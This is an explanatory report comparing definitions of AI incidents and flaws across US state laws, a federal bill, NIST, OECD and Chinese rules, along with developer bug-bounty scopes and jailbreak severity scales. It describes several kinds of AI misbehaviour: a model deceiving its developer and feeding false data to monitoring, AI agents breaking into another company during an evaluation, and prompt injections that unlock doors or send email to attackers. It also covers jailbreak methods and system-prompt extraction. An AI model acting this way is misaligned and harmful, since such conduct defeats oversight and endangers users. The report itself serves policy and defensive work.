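- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

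The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have almost identically worded definitions. In New York, this was deliberate. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the legislature's bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in.

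### How much harm there has to be

Under all three laws, only the deception category clearly applies before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has no critical safety incident to report under these laws. The EU's code of practice would require a developer that follows it to report the theft within five days.

It is somewhat unclear whether the category for catastrophic risks covers smaller harms. Suppose a model acting without human supervision carries out a cyberattack that costs a hospital $2 million. The law lists cyberattacks, but the loss is far below the $1 billion threshold, so the developer could reasonably argue that no catastrophic risk has materialised.

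A single injury can be reportable under the other two harm categories, depending on its cause. If the pharmacy's chatbot runs on a frontier model and a customer bleeds after taking a dose the chatbot made up, she has suffered a bodily injury. But few people would say the developer lost control of the model, since it was answering a question as usual. The laws don't define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue for a broader meaning, but the better reading is that her injury is not reportable.

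California and New York both considered wider definitions of an incident. An amendment to California's SB 53 limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's original bill also covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Under that wording, developers could have had to report a stolen model before anybody used it. The final laws spare developers from reporting many uncertain cases, but the states also learn less about events that could have caused harm.

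### When the model acts by itself

Loss of control and deception are both critical safety incidents that a model can cause without a human attacker. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

This wording avoids the question of whether a model can commit a crime, but intent still matters because murder and theft depend partly on the person's state of mind. If an AI agent shuts down a ventilation system by mistake and 60 people die, a court would have to decide which hypothetical human to compare it with. A human who made an honest mistake would not be a murderer. The laws don't make this comparison for "cyberattack", and they don't define the term.

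California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but its deception category covers deception of the model's own developer, and the intrusion was aimed at another company. Without an injury or a loss on a catastrophic scale, OpenAI would have had to report the incident under the state law only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception, and the agents were in an evaluation of their hacking ability.

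### Reporting times

The three states differ more over deadlines than over definitions:

| State | Duty starts | Time to report | Counted from | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
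| Illinois | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

New York's reporting times come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's start date. Illinois developers don't have to publish a safety framework until 2028, but that delay doesn't apply to incident reports. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from an incident must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

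When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer finds logs suggesting that its model has been feeding false data to the monitoring software, and that engineers confirm this on 10 March. If the logs already support a reasonable belief that the model's conduct meets the definition, New York and Illinois require a report by 4 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, so a developer that treats the confirmation as the discovery has until 25 March.

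Every frontier developer has to report, but New York and Illinois can fine only those with annual revenues above $500 million. The fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public can also submit reports in each state. The agencies must review developers' reports but don't have to review those from the public.

### The federal bill that separated safety from security

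All three states allow a developer to follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state agency has designated it as equivalent. Congress has considered definitions that could have supported one. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill by the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Thom Tillis, defined four terms:

- An *AI safety incident* is an event that increases the risk that an AI system's operation will cause physical or psychological harm, or endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
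- An *AI security incident* is an event that increases either a third party's ability to manipulate an AI system in order to subvert confidentiality, integrity or availability, or the risk that the system operates in a way that lets a third party extract information about it.
- An *AI security vulnerability* is a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert those three properties without authorisation.
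- *Counter-artificial intelligence* means techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning how to manipulate one, in order to subvert the same properties.

The bill therefore counted an incident as a security incident if a third party was involved, and as a safety incident if it created danger, whatever the cause. Neither kind required actual harm. If the pharmacist catches a double dose before the customer takes it, the chatbot's answer is still a safety incident because it increased the risk of physical harm. Warner and Tillis (2024), in *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, argued that recording near misses helps organisations spot trends and prevent later incidents, and said incident reporting had strengthened the safety culture in industries such as aviation.

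The security definition is broader than its sponsors probably intended. Read literally, it makes a conference talk about a new prompt injection method a security incident, because the talk increases other people's ability to manipulate chatbots. The wording about extracting information is even broader, because anyone who asks a public chatbot questions learns something about its behaviour.

Some incidents may fit neither definition. If the pharmacy's chatbot accidentally shows a customer a stranger's prescription, the leak would not be a security incident, because no third party manipulated the chatbot and the information concerns a person rather than the AI system. It would be a safety incident only if it raised the risk of psychological harm or some other listed danger. Mindgard's manipulation of Doctronic's chatbot would fit both definitions, because a third party corrupted the output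 and the output was a dangerous dose, although the bill called for a database that would "sufficiently differentiate" between safety and security incidents.

NIST would have run that database with CISA. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could have contributed voluntarily, and NIST would have decided which incidents posed a material risk. The bill would also have required NIST and CISA to adapt the National Vulnerability Database and the CVE Program to AI, and to identify which characteristics of AI vulnerabilities make those two systems unsuitable. AIP's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists only one action on the bill, its introduction on 1 May 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

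Congress does not appear to have adopted a general definition of a reportable AI incident in 2025 or 2026. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describes New York's separate standard as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state laws with comprehensive federal legislation.

### What NIST means by safe and secure

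The bill took part of its safety definition from existing guidance. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, a safe AI system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The bill's wording about these dangers is almost the same. NIST took the wording from an ISO/IEC document on trustworthiness.

The framework treats "secure and resilient" as one characteristic with two parts. A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. It is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment or use. A flood that destroys the pharmacy's server would test the system's resilience, even though nobody attacked it. NIST regards resilience as part of security, so its definition of security is broader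 than the Senate bill's.

The accidental prescription leak is also easier to classify. A customer saw a record she wasn't authorized to see, which the system's protections should have prevented. NIST lists privacy as a separate characteristic, so the pharmacy could record the leak as a failure of both security and privacy. This overlap causes little trouble because NIST's guide to managing risk doesn't require reports, so nobody has to choose a single recipient.

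NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks, and the bill's examples of techniques match the types of attack in the taxonomy's January 2024 edition. NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI takes its definition of an incident almost word for word from the OECD. This gives the OECD's wording some standing in American guidance, but it doesn't create a federal duty to report anything.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

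The OECD developed its definitions from a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, count an event or circumstance, or several events together, as an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
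- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A single minor injury can qualify as an AI incident. Health includes mental health, and property includes financial losses, so the pensioners who lose their savings to the fraudster with the translation program have suffered harm. The program worked as its makers designed it, but Perset and Aranda count harm from use outside a system's intended purpose and from misuse, whether intentional or unintentional. They also count harm during development, so a company that infringes copyright by training a model on protected books can cause an AI incident before it releases the model.

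A *serious* AI incident causes the same kinds of harm at a more severe level, such as death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda aligned this definition with the draft EU AI Act. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious, and note that several smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. An AI *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

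An AI *hazard* is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's introduction to the definitions, explains that incidents involve actual harm and hazards involve potential harm. Both incidents and hazards can result from attacks or accidents.

### Why a near miss is only a hazard

Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses under hazards. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives 40 dangerous doses in a year. A pharmacist catches 37 of them, but three customers take the other doses and bleed. Under the OECD's definitions, there have been three incidents and 37 hazards.

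The next year the pharmacy cuts the pharmacist's hours. The chatbot again gives 40 dangerous doses, but the pharmacist catches only 20, and the other 20 customers are hurt. The number of incidents rises from three to 20, although the chatbot is no worse. The total including near misses is 40 in both years, which points to the pharmacist's shorter hours as the cause. Someone who looked only at incidents might blame a software update instead.

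The same 40 doses would produce different totals elsewhere. Under the Secure AI Act, all 40 answers would have been safety incidents in each year, while under California's law probably none would have been. A newspaper that compared "AI incidents" across these systems could conclude that one place was much more dangerous than another when only the definitions differed.

The OECD also uses "hazard" differently from safety engineers. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the hazard is the chatbot's continuing tendency to invent doses. The OECD counts both that tendency and each wrong dose that a pharmacist catches as hazards. A database that uses one label for both would need another field to separate the tendency, which needs repair, from the caught doses, which are evidence of how often it causes trouble.

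The OECD's wording has not settled what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and the paper's own working definition includes near misses. The OECD's monitor also uses the term inconsistently. Its AI-generated entry on Doctronic calls the programme an incident partly because of a "significant risk of harm", but the OECD's 2024 definitions class a risk without harm as a hazard.

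### A common form without a common duty

In 2025 the OECD followed the definitions with a reporting form. For *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its AI incidents monitor, its portal on product recalls and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, and added others that supplied essential details. The final form has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

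The criteria fall into eight groups. Some describe the event, such as its date and the severity of the harm, and others describe the AI system, including its data, model, task and output. The form covers hazards as well as incidents, so the pharmacist could use it to report a dose she caught. Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report. They plan to test the form by allowing public submissions to the OECD's monitor, which collects cases from news media.

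The OECD's common reporting form for AI incidents is designed for both voluntary and mandatory reporting, but each country decides which events must be reported. The OECD's listing, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), describes the framework as non-binding. If one country required reports of near misses and another required only reports of serious incidents, both could use the form, but their totals would not be comparable. The form also doesn't specify when a government should involve other countries. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs more than a national response.

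### China's division between technology and use

China's main classification of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published in Chinese and English in September 2024. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. The English version uses the word "safety", but the Chinese word also means "security".

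Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. They include both unreliable output and adversarial attacks, so the category covers the chatbot's invented dose as well as an attacker's attempt to fool the chatbot. The entry on data leaks covers careless handling, unauthorised access, malicious attacks and users who coax a system into revealing information. The pharmacy's leak would therefore be the same type of risk whether a thief stole the record or the chatbot revealed it unprompted.

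Application risks come from how people use AI. The framework lists the use of AI for crime among them, so the fraudster's letters to pensioners are an example. Another is an office worker pasting confidential files into a public chatbot, even though the worker intends no harm.

This division helps show whether a developer should change the model or someone should control its use, but the boundary is not always clear. The 2024 version lists the danger that AI escapes human control under ethics, among the application risks, although an engineer might well trace it to how developers trained the model. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, adds a third group for wider consequences of AI's use, such as effects on employment.

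The framework is guidance and doesn't require anyone to report a risk. The nearest general reporting rule is the Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. They define an incident as an event that damages networks, information systems, or their data and applications, and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human action, a vulnerability, a defect or failure in software or hardware, or a natural disaster. The measures can cover an AI product as part of a computer system, but they don't define AI incidents separately.

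The operator of the network must report incidents that reach at least the second-lowest of four levels, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. An ordinary operator has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace authority, and an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell its own regulator and the police. A leak of the neighbour's prescription would be far below the threshold, but a national pharmacy chain could exceed it by accidentally exposing all its customers' records.

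China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI impose a duty to act and report that has no harm threshold. If a provider of a service open to the public discovers illegal content, it must stop producing and spreading it, correct the problem, for instance by further training the model, and report to the authorities. It must also act and report if it discovers users using the service for illegal activities. This is close to a policy-violation definition, except that the state writes the policy. The forbidden content includes material that endangers national security or incites the overthrow of the socialist system, so a provider could have to report a political statement that has injured nobody.

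Chinese guidance recognises the wrong dose as a problem, although it is not obviously illegal content. TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated into English, list 31 risks, including inaccurate or unreliable content from services with high safety needs, such as medical information. The pharmacy would have to consider invented doses when it assessed its chatbot under these requirements, but it would not necessarily have to report each one.

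### The definitions by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction and term | Harm threshold | Role of intent | Near misses | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: critical safety incident | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm; none for deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | No human attacker needed, but some listed crimes imply intent | Excluded, except for some deception by a model | Frontier developers must; the public may |
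| US Secure AI Act (lapsed bill): AI safety incident | None; increased risk is enough | Irrelevant | Included | Anyone in the listed groups, voluntarily |
| US Secure AI Act (lapsed bill): AI security incident | None; increased exposure to a third party is enough | Manipulation aims to subvert security; extraction of information needs no bad intent | Included | The same groups, voluntarily |
| NIST risk management framework: safe; secure and resilient | Describes qualities, not events | Security concerns unauthorised access; resilience includes accidents | Not addressed by the definitions | No reporting duty |
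| OECD: AI incident | Actual harm, including minor or financial harm | Irrelevant | Excluded | Anyone, voluntarily, unless a country requires it |
| OECD: AI hazard | Plausible harm | Irrelevant | Included | The same |
| China: inherent and application risks | Possible harm | Doesn't decide the category | Not a separate category | No reporting duty |
| China: cybersecurity incident | Actual damage, above a set level for mandatory reports | Irrelevant | Excluded | Network operators |
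| China: illegal generated content | None; the content is enough | Irrelevant | Not applicable | Providers of public generative AI services |

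## What do AI developers accept as a flaw?

AI developers mostly accept a report if an attacker could use the problem against someone else, for instance to read their email. They usually reject reports of jailbreaks that only change what a user sees in their own chat, and they direct complaints about bad answers to separate forms. Since July 2026, Anthropic has invited reports of jailbreaks that help with hacking.

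### What an injected prompt can do

Google extended its abuse programme to AI products in 2023. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Engineers can fix the loophole behind a security vulnerability, but an abuse risk is often inherent to the feature, so Google would normally keep the feature and protect it against exploitation at scale. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot sends a reminder to any address a visitor enters. A prankster could enter a neighbour's address 5,000 times without exploiting a security vulnerability. The pharmacy would keep the reminders but could limit how many it sends to one address in a day.

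Google has since created a separate reward programme for AI. By then researchers had earned more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Under the new rules, a single panel considers both abuse and security rewards and pays the higher one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains. A researcher therefore doesn't lose money by choosing the wrong label. This makes the distinction between safety and security matter less in practice, but only for problems that qualify for either reward.

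"Rogue actions" are at the top of Google's list of AI bugs. *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the examples of a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that makes an AI summarise a victim's email and send the summary to the attacker. The discharge letter that makes the pharmacy's chatbot send out a customer's prescriptions closely resembles the second example.

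Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues (roughly, cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intended). The two accounts are compatible if Google judges a prompt injection by its result. An injection that unlocks a door would qualify, while one that only makes a chatbot swear would be a content problem. This would also explain why Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere.

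At OpenAI the discharge letter would be a matter for the safety programme, while Google's combined panel wouldn't need to choose a label.

In *Explained*, Kumari says Microsoft wants people to judge a jailbreak's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone. On that view, the same jailbreak could be trivial in a chatbot that only generates text and serious in one that can open customer records.

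### Why most jailbreaks stay out

Google excludes jailbreaks because they have a limited effect on other users and because it found it hard to tell when two were duplicates. Duplicates matter because Google pays the first person to report a problem. An engineer can see that two reports of the same missing login check need only one fix, but may not know whether two prompts that differ by a few sentences exploit the same gap. A strict rule on duplicates could deny a reward to someone who had found something new, while a lenient one would encourage people to submit rewordings.

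In Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, Google staff set out earlier criteria that also excluded harm "already possible with other tools". They gave the example of a model that answers a harmful question when the answer is already online. Such an answer might still break Google's rules for the model, so this criterion is narrower than a definition based on policy violations. It depends on whether the model has made an attacker's work any easier.

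OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its general bounty programmes but has sought them in a separate one, where the subject is more dangerous and it chose who took part. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) noted in July that the ChatGPT bounty still excluded jailbreaks. According to Feedbagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000*, OpenAI has also run a bounty for GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, for which it invited people with expertise in AI testing, security or biosecurity.

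Anthropic started with a similar arrangement, launching an invitation-only bounty for model safety in 2024. When it brought back its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. El lado del mal says the government had banned the model because of a jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* more cautiously calls it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

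To say what counts as a cyber jailbreak, a company first has to say what its model should refuse. Anthropic divides requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- *Prohibited use*, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic intends to block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as breaking into a system to test its defences. Anthropic expects to block this until it can limit access to people it trusts.
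- *Low-risk dual use*, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic allows many of these requests but still blocks a large share as a precaution.
- *Benign use*, such as fixing a known vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't intend to block this, though it sometimes does by mistake.

In the second category, a professional tester with a client's permission may type the same request as a criminal, so for now Anthropic aims to refuse both. If the tester got past the refusal, Anthropic would presumably want to know how, even though the tester meant no harm.

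Problems that these cyber safeguards don't cover include scams without malicious software, cheating in games, and getting past the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Anthropic has separate safeguards for some of these and doesn't consider others harmful. It also doesn't count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, as a flaw, because Anthropic publishes those instructions. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, treat a company's hidden instructions as information that should stay confidential. A company that kept its system prompt secret could reasonably call the same disclosure a leak.

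### When there is no attacker

OpenAI's Report Content form is for harmful content that nobody provoked. Longpre and colleagues say general users and developers can use it to report content that doesn't align with "expectations or policy". This wording would cover the pharmacy's wrong dose if the chatbot were OpenAI's, because the customer expected a correct one. But they classify what the form covers as safety incidents, so it is less clear that OpenAI would want a report before anyone had relied on the dose.

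Google has a feedback function in its products and a separate channel for possible copyright violations. Its earlier criteria excluded these violations from the reward programme.

The choice of channel can affect what happens to a report. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's security form, hosted by Bugcrowd, came with a process for coordinating with other organisations and a path to publishing the problem, but they found neither for Report Content. Someone who reported a leak to OpenAI could therefore expect to publish it eventually, while the process offered no such path to someone who reported a dangerous answer. Many customers would need the opposite, because a dangerous answer is the problem that calls for a prompt public warning.

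### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues examined these forms in a survey of 12 reporting systems. They chose the most prominently discussed ones from AI developers, incident databases, security organisations and other bodies that collect reports of AI problems or propose to. Two of the 12 belong to OpenAI and none to Microsoft. For each system, they recorded the scope, categories, number of fields and sharing rules, then checked which information the form explicitly requested. They consulted the forms between July 2025 and January 2026.

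| System | What it accepts | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordination with others | Path to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI reward programme) | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (Report Content) | Safety incidents | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
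| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty platform | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents, with restrictions | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
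| AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organisations, and nine have a path to publication. The systems are well-known ones, not a random sample, and one of them, the OECD's, was a proposed framework that the public couldn't yet use to submit reports.

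None of the four company forms accepts reports of hazards, and the people who run the databases that do accept them can't retrain a model. OpenAI may have narrowed this gap, because it opened its safety programme six months after Longpre and colleagues consulted its Bugcrowd form.

The forms also differ in how much work they require. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields, four of them mandatory, while MITRE ATLAS's has 53. People are more likely to finish a short form, but it may not give the recipient enough information to reproduce the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. The same Claude model, for example, may behave differently on Anthropic's website and inside another company's programming tool. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text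 box.

Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, since this affects how urgently they have to act. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google include this question. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and Longpre and colleagues link this to the habit of posting jailbreaks on social media.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

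A company that accepts jailbreaks as flaws needs a way to identify the serious ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework roughly corresponds to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software vulnerabilities. It covers only jailbreaks that get past safeguards against cyber misuse, so it would not apply to one that produced advice on poisons.

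Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
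| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes very expensive computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores from both categories to produce a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so the result isn't always a simple total.

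Suppose jailbreak A lets a user do one hacking task as well as a model without safeguards could, which scores 3 for capability gain. It can't be adapted to any other task, so it scores 0 for scope. A novice can run it, which scores 3, but finding it took an enormous amount of computing, which scores 0. Its severity score is 3 + 0 = 3 and its likelihood score is 3 + 0 = 3, for a total of 6 out of 12.

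Jailbreak B works for many kinds of attack, a novice can run it, and anyone can find it online, so it scores 3 on each of those components. But its capability gain is 0, because it gives the attacker only what a free tool already provides. Adding the scores would give B a total of 9 and rank it above A. The ceiling prevents this, because making help easier to get adds little danger if attackers already have help that is just as good.

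B could still be harmful. The Forum says a developer should handle a jailbreak that scores 0 through its ordinary policies and security ratings. The framework measures how urgent a jailbreak is, not whether it is a flaw, and B could be a flaw under Longpre and colleagues' definition because it breaks the developer's rules.

The score for capability gain can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but finding it today counts as zero capability gain because ordinary scanners already detect it.

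Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four very similar components and rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Scoring ends if the capability gain is zero. Otherwise the total sets a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower, for example because no repair is available in the near term. The lack of a quick repair can therefore raise a jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's scale, whereas in OpenAI's safety programme it can be a reason not to reward an unlisted flaw. Both rules make sense, because Anthropic's scale measures danger while OpenAI is deciding which reports it can act on.

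0DIN rates jailbreaks without considering capability gain. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*),

where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of test subjects to which someone can adapt the jailbreak, and *F* the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity. It scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

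Jailbreak B would score 9.4 on this scale if it worked on every vendor, model and subject with 80% fidelity, even though it gives attackers nothing new. 0DIN's score is more useful than capability gain to a developer that wants to know how badly its safeguards have failed, but less useful to a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to stay available.

The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on it in the meantime.

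### When the company that fixes a flaw also defines it

Companies have good reasons to keep their reward programmes narrow. Paying outsiders for reports requires rules that both sides can apply, and staff who review 1,000 versions of one jailbreak have less time for a leak. The developer also usually knows best how its product works and what it can repair. But a narrow scope also saves the company money and embarrassment, and an outsider often can't tell which reasons mattered more. Developers who write their own policies can define a flaw so that it doesn't count as one, and they can also put it on the programme's list of exclusions.

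The jailbreak scales could give developers a similar advantage. Scoring a jailbreak 3 for capability gain under the Forum's framework requires comparing the jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards. Developers can run the model without safeguards, but outside researchers generally can't, so they are poorly placed to dispute the component that matters most. An independent evaluator with access to both versions could check the score.

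A moving baseline also makes one developer's rating depend on what its competitors release. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model would lose much of their capability gain. The smaller gain would be accurate, since attackers could use the rival's model instead. But if several developers reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to improve its own.

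Other developers may never hear about a jailbreak that a company rejects or quietly fixes. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when several models could have the same vulnerability. AI Frontiers reports that one of its authors combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. Other people can probably do the same, so refusing to discuss these jailbreaks does little to keep them secret.

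Anthropic's new channel shows that a company can widen its scope when ignoring a problem harms the company enough, in this case partly by keeping a product off the market for a time. A wrong dose from a chatbot is less likely to put similar pressure on its developer, because the injuries would be scattered among customers who might not know that the chatbot had made the same mistake before.

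## Do the taxonomies and definitions classify the same case alike?

The taxonomies and definitions often classify the same case differently. A prompt injection that leaks email is a vulnerability under the security definitions but doesn't fit the term "hazard" well. Chatbot advice that helps put a man in hospital is clearly a hazard, but it is doubtful whether it counts as a vulnerability. The taxonomies also give one case different labels, usually because they classify different things. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the AIAAIC repository sorts events by the kind of harm, so both labels can be right.

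### What each taxonomy sorts

The current edition of NIST's AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index groups attacks mainly by goal: making a system unavailable, making it behave wrongly, extracting private information or, with generative AI, misusing the system for something its developer forbids. The remaining heading, "Supply chain attacks", refers to a route into the system. Someone who tampers with a model before a company downloads it could have any of these goals.

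NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) can list one technique under several headings, because a technique can serve several goals. NIST calls instructions hidden in a document "indirect prompt injection" and lists them under availability, integrity and privacy. When the attacker is the user, NIST calls the technique just "prompt injection" and lists it under those three headings and misuse. The taxonomy excludes failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so it doesn't cover the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose. The report's web page notes an error on the page where the index begins, so anyone copying the index into a database may need to look for a correction.

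MITRE ATLAS also covers attacks, but it divides each one into steps. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques, with ways to counter them. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A single attack to steal the pharmacy's records might involve four tactics in sequence: finding out which model the chatbot uses, getting access to it, collecting the records and sending them out.

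Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 of them from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so that number may have changed. The phase of work that ended in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and subtechniques, so an analyst today might label a case differently than in 2024.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models, and released the current edition in August (OWASP, 2026). The risks are of several kinds. Prompt injection is something that happens to a model, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design mistake, in which an application has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. If the pharmacy's chatbot could email any record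 to anyone, and a hidden instruction made it do so, all three labels would fit.

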